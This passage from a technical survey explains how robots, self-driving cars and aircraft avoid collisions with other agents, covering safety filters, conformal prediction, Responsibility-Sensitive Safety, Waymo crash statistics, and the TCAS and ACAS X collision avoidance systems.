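In the second experiment, the rover had to visit the places whose altitude was most uncertain. The comparison agent used a similar individual test but did not predict what the other rovers would do. The new algorithm was much safer but visited slightly fewer new places.

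These results come from conditions that suit the algorithm. The other 19 rovers had the same reward, and their policies belonged to the family the algorithm assumes. The movement errors also made collisions less likely. Each 1-metre move had a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.32 metres in each direction, and rovers collided only if they came within 0.1 metres of each other. Even two rovers that aimed at the same point would collide only about 2.5% of the time, far below the 30% risk that c = 0.7 allows. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the joint test rejected an action.

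In the quadcopter test, the new algorithm controlled one of the two aircraft carrying an item. The other took a random action 10% of the time and otherwise took the action it had learned to value most. An episode ended after 100 steps or at the first safety violation. The random error in each direction was about three times as large as the intended move of 0.1 units, so the aircraft tended to drift apart unless they corrected for it. Over 10 runs of 100 episodes, the algorithm collected more reward and stayed safe longer than the agent that learned from penalties and the states of all agents. Zhu and colleagues did not test the algorithm on real robots.

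### What a limit on each step guarantees

If every step of a 50-step episode only just met the limit of 0.7, the guaranteed probability of a safe episode would be 0.7⁵⁰, or about 1 in 56 million. The actual probability is usually much higher because the rover is not in danger at every step, but the limit alone gives almost no assurance. To guarantee a 99% probability of a safe episode, c would have to be about 0.9998.

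Since the test looks only one step ahead, Zhu and colleagues suggest simulating several steps and choosing the safest option.

Assuming a common reward can make the predictions badly wrong. Suppose a neighbour always drives downhill because it is looking for ice. Its moves do not match the estimated values, so the fitted temperature becomes very high and each of its four moves gets a probability of about 25%. Moving to where the neighbour is certain to go then has an lc of about 0.75 and passes the test. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold in practice and propose learning the others' rewards or policies directly.

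Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, calculate a guarantee for a whole run. Their agents know the joint state but not one another's next actions. They measure the risk of a random loss C with

R(C) = (1/β) · ln E[exp(βC)],

where β > 0 now sets how strongly the filter reacts to rare, severe losses. If a loss of 10 occurs with a probability of 1%, the average loss is 0.1, but with β = 1 the risk is 5.4. For very small β, R approaches the average, and for very large β it approaches the worst case.

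Each agent looks for an action that keeps this risk low enough whatever the others do. If one agent finds such an action, the whole group satisfies the safety condition. If none does, all agents stay close to a safe policy computed in advance. This fallback requires every agent to run the same filter, so it doesn't work with unfamiliar agents.

The filter guarantees that a group starting at the edge of the safe set stays safe for K steps with a probability of at least

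(1 − exp(−βm))^K,

where m is a margin that the engineers choose. With βm = 5, the guarantee over 50 steps is 71%, and with βm = 10 it is 99.8%. But a larger β or m also makes the safety condition harder to satisfy. In their simulations, Lederer and colleagues set m to zero, in which case the formula guarantees nothing beyond the first step. The number of violations nevertheless fell as β increased, in groups of two, three and four agents.

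### Turning past errors into a safety region

Conformal prediction measures how wrong a method of predicting another agent's path has been, then uses those errors to calculate a region around the next prediction that contains the agent's actual path with a chosen probability. It works with any prediction method and doesn't need a model of the agent's goals or policy.

Suppose a robot has recorded 19 encounters with pedestrians. For each one, it notes the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any time during the encounter. If N is the number of recorded errors and α the accepted probability of failure, the radius of the region is the k-th smallest error, where

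k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 0.8 metres and the robot must stay 0.5 metres from pedestrians, it plans a path that is always at least 1.3 metres from the predicted one.

If the new encounter is of the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors, so the probability that it is among the 18 smallest is at least 18/20, or 90%. A 99% guarantee would require k to be 20, but there are only 19 recorded errors, so the robot would need at least 99 encounters.

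The 90% probability applies to the whole encounter because each recorded error is the largest one during an encounter, so it doesn't shrink with every step as the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues does. But it applies to each neighbour separately. If five regions each hold with 90% probability, all five might hold at once only half the time. The robot can avoid this by recording the largest error among all neighbours.

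*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) combined these regions with a controller that plans ahead and demonstrated the combination in simulations of a mobile robot and a self-driving car.

### When the other agent reacts

The calculation is valid only if new encounters resemble the recorded ones, but the robot's own plan can change how others behave. Pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car may hesitate when the same car speeds up. The recorded errors then no longer represent those the car will face.

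For example, suppose pedestrians deviate more from their predicted path when the robot plans to pass closer, so that the radius needed for 90% is

q = 1.2 − 0.5r,

where r is the radius the robot currently uses, in metres. With a cautious radius of 2 metres, the errors are small and q is 0.2. If the robot adopts 0.2 as its new radius, it passes much closer, the pedestrians react more strongly, and the radius it needs rises to 1.1 metres. Its region of 0.2 metres now contains far fewer than 90% of the paths.

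If the robot repeatedly collects new data and recalculates, its radius changes from 0.2 to 1.1, then 0.65, then 0.875 metres, and gradually approaches a fixed point at 0.8, where recalculating gives the same radius. If pedestrians reacted three times as strongly, each recalculation would move the radius further from the fixed point.

### Repeating the calibration

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use this repeated calibration, but dampen the changes by moving only 80% or 90% of the way to each new radius. They prove that the process converges if the radius and the behaviour respond weakly enough to changes in each other, meaning that the product of the two sensitivities is below 1.

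They tested it in simulations of agents crossing a circle. With two agents, only one used prediction regions, and at most 15% of positions were meant to fall outside them. With three agents, all three used regions, and the limit was 10%. An agent succeeded if it reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Method | Collisions (2 agents) | Outside region (2 agents) | Success (2 agents) | Collisions (3 agents) | Outside region (3 agents) | Success (3 agents) |
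|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regions | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retrained predictor | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

A single calibration produced regions that were much too large with two agents, which sometimes led to deadlock, and much too small with three. The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict. Retraining the predictor as well as updating the regions gave the best overall results. However, with two agents it led to three collisions in 200 test runs, while a single calibration led to none.

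Repeated calibration without retraining slightly exceeded the 10% limit with three agents. Binny and Dixit also report that the regions started changing again when they continued the process, so their stopping point was unstable. Even when the process converges, the guarantee applies only at the end. Until then, the agents collect data with regions that may be too small.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) instead alternates between planning the robot's path and calibrating predictions of how people will respond to that path. In simulated crowds, it balanced efficiency and consideration for pedestrians well. Cases where the robot finds no feasible path remain for future work.

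### Adding a margin for the next change

A robot can stay safe during the process if it enlarges each new region in advance. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start with a radius that is large enough to be safe and choose each new radius so that

r_new = q + κ · |r_new − r_old|.

Here q is the radius calculated from the latest data, and κ is an upper bound on how much the prediction errors grow per metre of change in the radius. In the pedestrian example, κ is 0.5, r_old is 2 metres and q is 0.2 metres. The solution is r_new = 0.8 metres, which is the stable value, so the robot never uses the dangerous radius of 0.2 metres.

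The method also allows for an unlucky sample. For a 90% region from 1,000 runs, it uses the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st, so the region has at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence.

In the first test, a simulated car passed a pedestrian who tended to move away from it, and the predictor did not account for this reaction. With the margin, the radius shrank to about 0.78 and the region kept its 90% coverage. When the car recalibrated without a margin, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and then recovered. With calibration data from the first round or from pedestrians who did not react, the radius was about 0.54 and coverage also collapsed.

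Low coverage doesn't necessarily lead to collisions, since a pedestrian can leave the predicted region by stepping away from the car. In the second test, where one quadcopter flew among five others, no method caused any collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other five, which had learned together to avoid collisions and reacted little to the changes. The test mainly shows that the margin need not make the robot overly cautious. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre, compared with 1.31 metres for a single calibration, and the quadcopter made more progress towards its goals.

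The method's weak point is κ, which depends partly on how strongly the other agents react. The robot therefore needs a bound on these reactions, even though it doesn't know the agents' policies. Engineers can estimate the bound from data, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate's accuracy. The proof that the radius converges also requires κ to be below one third, although the radius still settled in the quadcopter test, where κ was 0.6.

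Every round also needs many encounters with the same kind of agents (1,000 in the first test and 200 in the second). If the robot moves to a city with denser traffic or different social norms, the old data may no longer apply, even if the robot's own plan stays the same. *When Environments Shift* (2026) develops a version of conformal planning for such changes.

Robots in a team can collect this data together, but their errors are not independent because the robots react to one another. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore combine the errors of all robots of the same type into one value per mission. Five identical robots that fly 200 missions together provide 200 independent values, not 1,000. The robots calculate these values and the resulting safety margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours, so the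 method is for cooperating teams, not for encounters with unfamiliar robots.

### How strong a reaction data can handle

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove a general limit for predictions that influence what they predict. Their examples include lending, where a bank's decision to grant a loan affects whether the customer can repay it. They measure the strength of this influence with a number L, which bounds how much the probability of any event can change relative to a change in the predictor.

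If L can be 1 or more, any method with a finite amount of data will either miss the chosen coverage in some possible environment or give a useless region that contains every possible outcome. For a robot, such a region would mean that the other agent could be anywhere.

The proof uses two environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. The probability of an event is always slightly higher than the predictor's estimate in the first environment and slightly lower in the second. Repeated updates therefore push the estimate close to 1 in the first and close to 0 in the second. A method with limited data can't determine which outcome will occur.

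If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with no reaction (L = 0), it takes four times as much data at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. These figures describe the hardest environments with a given L, so a robot among real pedestrians may need less data. However, its engineers could rely on that only if they knew more than L about how the pedestrians react.

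## Collisions between vehicles on the road

Drivers cannot study every other driver in advance, and most never learn one another's policies, so they rely on a shared rule. The driver of a leading car doesn't need to know where the car behind is going, only that it has to keep its distance. Traffic is therefore at the middle of the three levels of prior agreement. The law states much of the shared rule vaguely, for example by requiring drivers to take reasonable care, and those parts have to be expressed in numbers before a computer can apply them.

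Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua propose such numbers in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident, and that traffic has no accidents if everyone complies. It isn't meant to keep a car out of every accident, because a car with others on all sides can't stop one of them from swerving into it, and could avoid such positions only by staying off the road.

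### The safe following distance

As in the platoon contract, each car is responsible for the gap in front of it. The gap is safe if the follower can avoid a collision in the worst case it has to consider. In this case, the leader suddenly brakes at b_max. The follower accelerates at a for a response time ρ, then brakes at only b_min. If the follower's speed is v_r and the leader's is v_f, the minimum safe distance is

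d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower has a response time of 1 second, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the follower covers 21 metres during the response time and reaches 22 m/s, then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop, while the leader stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

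Comparing the total distances is enough because the leader brakes harder than the follower. After the two cars reach the same speed, the leader is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

At 20 m/s, a car takes 2.8 seconds to cover 56.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves reject a rule that would require 1.5 seconds on a motorway, because drivers commonly leave much less. The result depends heavily on the chosen values:

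| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Response time of 0.2 s | 31.1 m |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |
| Leader brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Leader can stop instantly | 81.5 m |

An automated car that reacts faster than a person can follow at a shorter distance. The last row shows the strict worst case, in which the follower must treat every moving leader as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally.

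### The required response

When the gap falls below d_min, the situation is dangerous under RSS. During the response time, the follower may accelerate at up to a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must not start moving. The leader must not brake harder than b_max.

Two cars can collide only after their situation has become dangerous, and when it first becomes dangerous, the gap is still long enough for the required response. The follower therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the leader. The proof repeats this argument each time the situation becomes dangerous again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm this result for motion along the road.

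RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way, with a small allowance for ordinary weaving. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car following another in the same lane is already too close sideways, so it must brake when the gap ahead becomes too short. A car beside another is already too close along the road, so if it drifts too near, it must stop moving sideways. The car it was drifting toward can stay in its lane and need not brake.

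Each car works out its response to every neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. This avoids the problem of the robot between two approaching neighbours, which had to move left and right at once. The basic rules can require a car to brake or to stop moving sideways, but never to accelerate away from a neighbour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a leader had to speed up whenever someone approached too fast from behind, it might have to brake for a car ahead at the same time. But these rules do little to protect a car that is about to be hit from behind.

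Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* also requires a car to take evasive action when another driver doesn't respond properly, if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. The car predicts that the other car will keep its present acceleration, or stay stopped once it has braked to a halt, and looks for a path that avoids a collision and ends the dangerous situation. For example, it might veer into the next lane to avoid an object that suddenly appears, even if this breaks a rule about lane markings.

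### Right of way and hidden vehicles

Where two routes cross, RSS gives one of them priority. A car on the other route must normally be able to stop before the crossing. At 10 m/s and with the values above, it travels 11 metres during the response time and 18 metres while braking, so the situation can become dangerous from 29 metres away. The car with priority may drive on normally. If neither car had priority, both would have to brake and, by the symmetry argument for identical robots at a doorway, might never get moving again.

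Priority doesn't entitle a car to hit another in its way, a principle Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues summarize as "right of way is given, not taken". When a car is stuck in a junction after entering on red, a driver with a green light must still brake if there is enough distance.

A car must also allow for vehicles it can't see, but only those that behave within certain limits. Suppose a building hides the traffic on a main road. However slowly a car pulls out, a hidden vehicle could in theory be fast enough to hit it. RSS therefore lets the car assume a maximum speed for hidden vehicles, which depends on the place and on who has priority. The car may also assume that no pedestrian will jump out from behind a parked vehicle.

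These assumptions can lead to a collision in which neither car involved is clearly responsible. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance and can't see a stationary car further ahead. The leader swerves at the last moment, and the follower hits the stationary car. The follower was allowed to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from anything in front. The leader broke that rule but wasn't involved in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this gap in responsibility and prove that such a crash cannot occur if every road user complies with the rules.

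### Who chooses the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the proof from a single lane to junctions, pedestrians and hidden vehicles, and conclude that no collisions occur if all road users comply. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later defence of the model, repeats this condition and proposes that human-driven cars could also brake automatically according to RSS, which would help more of them comply.

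Even one violation can void the safety guarantee for cars that comply. A leader that crashes into an obstacle may stop almost instantly, decelerating much harder than the 8 m/s² its follower has allowed for. If the follower has kept a gap of 56.5 metres but reacts as slowly and brakes as gently as RSS permits, it hits the leader at about 14 m/s. A real car would probably brake harder, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will avoid a collision.

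The follower cannot measure how hard the leader can brake and has to assume a maximum. A higher maximum covers more cases but requires longer gaps, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. These could differ between human and automated drivers, and between dry and icy roads.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), it contains a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, which developers must consider in their safety models. The overview uses the example of whether a driver should expect a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road at any moment, or only what experience makes reasonably foreseeable. A companion document, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes how developers can find and validate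 values for these assumptions. According to the IEEE working group, following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

If developers choose different values, their cars can collide even though each obeys its own version of RSS. Suppose one manufacturer assumes that leaders brake at no more than 6 m/s², while another lets its cars brake at up to 9 m/s². With the other values unchanged, a car from the first manufacturer keeps a gap of 48 metres at 20 m/s, but it needs 59 metres behind a car from the second. If the leader brakes fully and the follower does only what its version requires, they collide at more than 9 m/s. Shields that used different arbitrary choices had the same kind of mismatch.

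*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticizes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for describing motion with equations but not stating its rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive the rules' logical consequences. The paper restates the rules as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. Another weakness of RSS is that its safety proof assumes the car perceives its surroundings correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. This lowers the risk of an error, but the proof still doesn't cover cases where both systems fail.

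*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) defends the general approach by arguing that avoiding every situation in which someone else could hit the car is neither possible nor meaningful. This is hard to dispute for ordinary roads, but it doesn't justify any particular braking limit.

### Being blameless and getting hurt

A driver can follow every rule and still be in a serious crash. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* describes a crash involving two driverless Waymo taxis. According to Waymo, one of the taxis was stopped at a traffic light when a truck hit it at more than 80 miles per hour on a road with a limit of 35. The impact pushed the taxi into a second Waymo in the next lane. One person suffered life-threatening injuries.

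An automated car can contribute to danger even when it bears no formal blame. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a motorway near San Francisco that it was not qualified to use. There was no shoulder, so it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got past safely, but a fifth swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The Waymo touched neither vehicle. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

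In Denver in August 2026, a driver hit the van ahead of him and pushed it into an empty Waymo that had stopped where there was no stop sign or traffic light. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that Waymo said the car was yielding to a pedestrian at the kerb, while the two drivers said it had stopped for no apparent reason. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely.

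RSS would assign responsibility in the same way. Its rule for following cars limits how hard the lead car may brake but doesn't require a good reason for braking. A car that often stopped unnecessarily could therefore cause many rear-end collisions without being responsible for any of them under this rule. Counting only the collisions a car is responsible for would miss this problem, so crash rates have to include those for which other drivers are responsible.

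### How often driverless cars crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that crash statistics could prove an automated car safe enough. They wanted fewer than one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they estimated for human drivers. Testing this at 30 miles per hour would take about 30 billion miles, and would have to start again after any change to the software. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That is less than 1% of the 30 billion miles, but enough to measure more common kinds of crash.

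Reporting rules make a fair comparison difficult. For years, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but more than half of all crashes in the United States are never reported to the police. To address this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read company reports of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that 22% would have been reported, including doubtful cases.

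Waymo cars without a human driver had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, with motorways excluded. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but this was based on few miles.

The Waymo was the striking vehicle in 11 of the 64 crashes. In rear-end collisions between two vehicles, it hit the one in front twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind 13 times. This was 40% below the human rate, but the sample is so small that the true rate could equal that of human drivers.

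No Waymo was involved in a fatal crash during this period, but this is weak evidence about fatality rates. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would average 1.1 involvements and would have none about a third of the time. By August 2026, Westword had counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars. In two of them, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, another car hit a pedestrian, who was thrown against a Waymo. Nobody considered the Waymo at fault in any of them.

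Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement of what people would report is subjective. They also note that 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, which makes injuries less likely, and that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A rate below this average therefore doesn't show that a car is as safe as a careful human driver.

Waymo's own figures, which cover more miles, also show fewer crashes. The company estimates that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which doesn't depend on what people report to the police, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than among human drivers in general. Compared with newer human-driven cars that have driver assistance, the reductions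 were 86% and 90%.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that automated and human-driven cars have. It includes all companies that report to NHTSA, even those that don't publish their mileage, so Jang cannot calculate crash rates. The study also summarizes peer-reviewed work by Kusano and colleagues on 56.7 million Waymo miles, in which the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Jang's data are consistent with this result: crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes in driverless operation as among human-driven cars.

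For rear-end crashes above a certain severity, Jang divides the number of times automated cars hit another vehicle by the number of times another vehicle hit them. The ratio for human drivers is 1, since each crash has one striking and one struck vehicle. For driverless cars it was 0.12, so they were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. Without Waymo, which supplied most of the data, the ratio was 0.14, but the uncertainty range was 0 to 0.45.

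A low ratio could also mean that automated cars brake abruptly and cause others to run into them. Jang finds no sign of this, because driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary no more often than human-driven ones. However, this comparison doesn't show how suddenly the driverless cars had stopped or slowed.

The companies' descriptions of crashes can also mislead. Using them, a language model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had hit something. Jang therefore used the contact points to calculate the ratio. The same slant could affect other counts based on the descriptions, including those by Teoh and colleagues, although human readers may notice more than the model did.

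Understanding AI examined more recent reports of 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. Other road users hit a Waymo from behind in 48 of these crashes, hit a stopped Waymo from another direction in 12, and ran into a moving Waymo in another 12. The table compares the three counts, with Jang's percentage calculated from the ratio of 0.12.

| Study | Crashes counted | Automated car was not the striking vehicle |
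|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 64 Waymo crashes that people might report to the police, 2021–2024 | 83% |
| Jang | Severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from all companies, 2021–2024 | about 89% |
| Understanding AI | 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or airbag, 2025–2026 | 92% |

The counts use different definitions, so the rise from 83% to 92% is not a trend. The total number of crashes is growing with the fleet. In Los Angeles County, Waymo reported 69 crashes in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The Waymo was stopped in 82 of the 2026 crashes.

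These results show that automated cars can drive among people with unknown policies and seldom hit them. The results do not directly test RSS, since Waymo's cars may follow other rules. They are also much weaker evidence about how automated cars interact with one another, because nearly all the other vehicles had human drivers.

### When two cars share the same mistake

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backwards-facing pickup truck at an angle across a traffic lane and a turning lane. One of Waymo's cars hit the pickup (Waymo, 2024). The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* names incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion as the safety risk. The Drive's *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes* explains that the software had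 misidentified the joined vehicles' direction of travel.

The two Waymos didn't endanger each other, but their errors were not independent. Suppose each of two human drivers misreads an unusual vehicle once in a thousand encounters. If their errors are independent, both misread the same vehicle once in a million. Two cars that run the same program and see the vehicle the same way may both misread it once in a thousand. An average crash rate doesn't show this difference because it doesn't measure whether errors occur together.

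Shared errors matter even more when the two cars meet. RSS requires a car to compensate for another driver's mistake if it can, but this helps little if both cars make the same mistake. For example, if their common software overestimates how well they can brake on a wet road, both will follow the car ahead too closely and brake too late.

Shared software also allows a company to correct an error everywhere at once. The recall covered software versions that predated a release of 20 December, nine days after the collisions. Until it has a correction, though, a company may have to restrict the whole fleet. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Bosnian news report, describes how California banned driverless Waymos from motorways after several had entered roadworks near San Francisco and tried to drive around a police roadblock. The company then suspended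 motorway driving across the United States. Both measures applied to the fleet rather than to individual cars, although it is not clear that all the cars involved had made the same error.

Cars from the same company have also hit each other. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between cars of Cruise, owned by General Motors, in April and May 2023. They don't give the causes, so it is unclear whether a shared error was involved.

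Automated cars from different companies are likely to encounter each other more often. The Los Angeles Times reports that Amazon's Zoox is already testing driverless cars in Los Angeles alongside Waymo, and that Tesla is expected to follow. Because their software differs, two such cars are less likely to misread a vehicle in the same way, but one may rely on a braking limit or priority rule that the other doesn't use.

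## Collisions between drones and between aircraft

Pilots, like drivers, often meet others whose plans they don't know, and the law gives them a shared rule that they can follow just by seeing each other. In the US, eCFR's *Right-of-way rules* require two aircraft that meet head-on to both turn right. If two aircraft of the same category converge at another angle, the one on the other's right has the right of way. An overtaking aircraft must turn right and pass well clear. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* have the same head-on rule.

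### Who gives way

Both pilots can follow the head-on rule at once, and it removes the ambiguity between passing on the left and on the right that can cause two robots using ORCA to fail. The rule for converging aircraft uses only their positions to determine which one gives way, so neither pilot needs to know the other's identity or equipment.

A computer needs a more exact version. Carreño, Moscato and colleagues, in *Interpretation and Formalization of the Right-of-Way Rules*, define aircraft B as being on A's right when

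(s_B − s_A) · v_A^⊥ > 0,

where s is a position, v_A is A's velocity and v_A^⊥ is that velocity turned 90° clockwise. Two aircraft converge only if each is ahead of the other and their straight paths would bring them closer than a chosen distance. The encounter counts as head-on if their directions differ by 180°, give or take a chosen angle.

Suppose A flies north and B flies west towards the same crossing point. B is on A's right and A is on B's left, so A must give way. If A still crosses B's path first, each aircraft is then on the other's right. Read literally, the right-of-way rule would give both priority. Carreño and colleagues give priority to neither, and used a proof-checking program to confirm that two aircraft never have the right of way at the same time.

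The regulation doesn't specify the angle that separates a head-on encounter from a converging one, so two programs may classify the same encounter differently. This is less dangerous than two cars assuming different braking limits, because an aircraft that gives way normally turns right to pass behind the other, and an aircraft whose program classifies the encounter as head-on also turns right.

The rule covers only pairs of aircraft. If three aircraft approach one point from directions 120° apart, each must give way to the one on its right and has priority over the one on its left. Carreño and colleagues point out that the rule also does not specify which aircraft has priority when one of them is stationary. Drones and helicopters often hover, which airliners cannot do.

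### Why looking out is not enough

To avoid another aircraft, a pilot has to notice it, recognize that it is on a collision course, choose a manoeuvre and wait for their own aircraft to respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites an official estimate of 12.5 seconds for the whole process. In that time, two airliners flying head-on at 250 m/s each get more than 6 kilometres closer to each other.

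Small drones are hard for pilots to see in time, even from a slow aircraft. A light aircraft at 60 m/s covers 750 metres in 12.5 seconds. From that distance, a drone 30 centimetres wide looks as large as a 2-millimetre dot 5 metres away. An aircraft on a collision course also stays in nearly the same place in the windscreen, and people notice moving objects more easily than stationary ones.

The NTSB report also quotes a 1991 Australian study that found that a traffic alert makes a pilot's search about eight times as effective. According to the study, see-and-avoid without alerts is acceptable only as a last resort at low closing speeds.

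Under US rules, a small unmanned aircraft must yield the right of way, according to CFI Notebook's *Right of Way*. This settles which aircraft has priority, but the drone or its pilot on the ground still has to detect the other aircraft.

### Agreeing on a direction by radio

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects nearby aircraft without relying on the pilot to see them. It sends radio queries to their transponders and uses the replies to work out their distance, altitude and approximate direction. In 1989, the United States issued a rule requiring TCAS on large airliners, three years after a collision near Cerritos, California, killed 82 people.

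The system first gives a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for another aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS II, the common version, gives a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". It never gives an instruction to turn, and it measures direction too imprecisely to determine the other aircraft's heading.

If both aircraft carry TCAS II, their systems coordinate to select opposite vertical directions. When one system selects a climb, it sends the other a message that rules out climbing above the first aircraft. If both select the same direction simultaneously, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its selection. This tie-break works because each address is unique, whereas two identical robots at a doorway have nothing to distinguish them.

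When two aircraft's collision avoidance systems (TCAS) agree on manoeuvres, the pilots still have to carry them out. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

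The TCAS instructions and the controller's plan could each have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed the same one. TCAS directed the two aircraft in opposite vertical directions, and the controller intended only the Tupolev to descend. However, the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the other crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had issued, and the international guidance of the time did not state clearly enough which instruction took precedence.

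Resolution advisories now take priority over controllers' instructions. The PSA Airlines manual, which the NTSB quotes, requires pilots to respond to an advisory immediately even when the two conflict, unless the response would endanger the flight. The design of TCAS is based on pilots responding to the first advisory within 5 seconds and to a reversal within 2.5 seconds.

### ACAS X

Engineers wrote the rules in TCAS by hand. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), instead uses the solution to a decision problem. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) describes this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. Such a process consists of the possible states of an encounter, the available advisories, the probabilities of moving between states and a score for each outcome. "Partially observable"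 means that the aircraft knows the true state only through imperfect measurements.

Engineers solve the problem before flight by working backwards from the end of an encounter. If c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a in state s, the total expected cost is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′).

The sum is over all possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each one, and the minimum is over the next advisories a′. The results are stored in a table. During flight, the system estimates the probability of each state, uses these probabilities to weight the table's values, and selects the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

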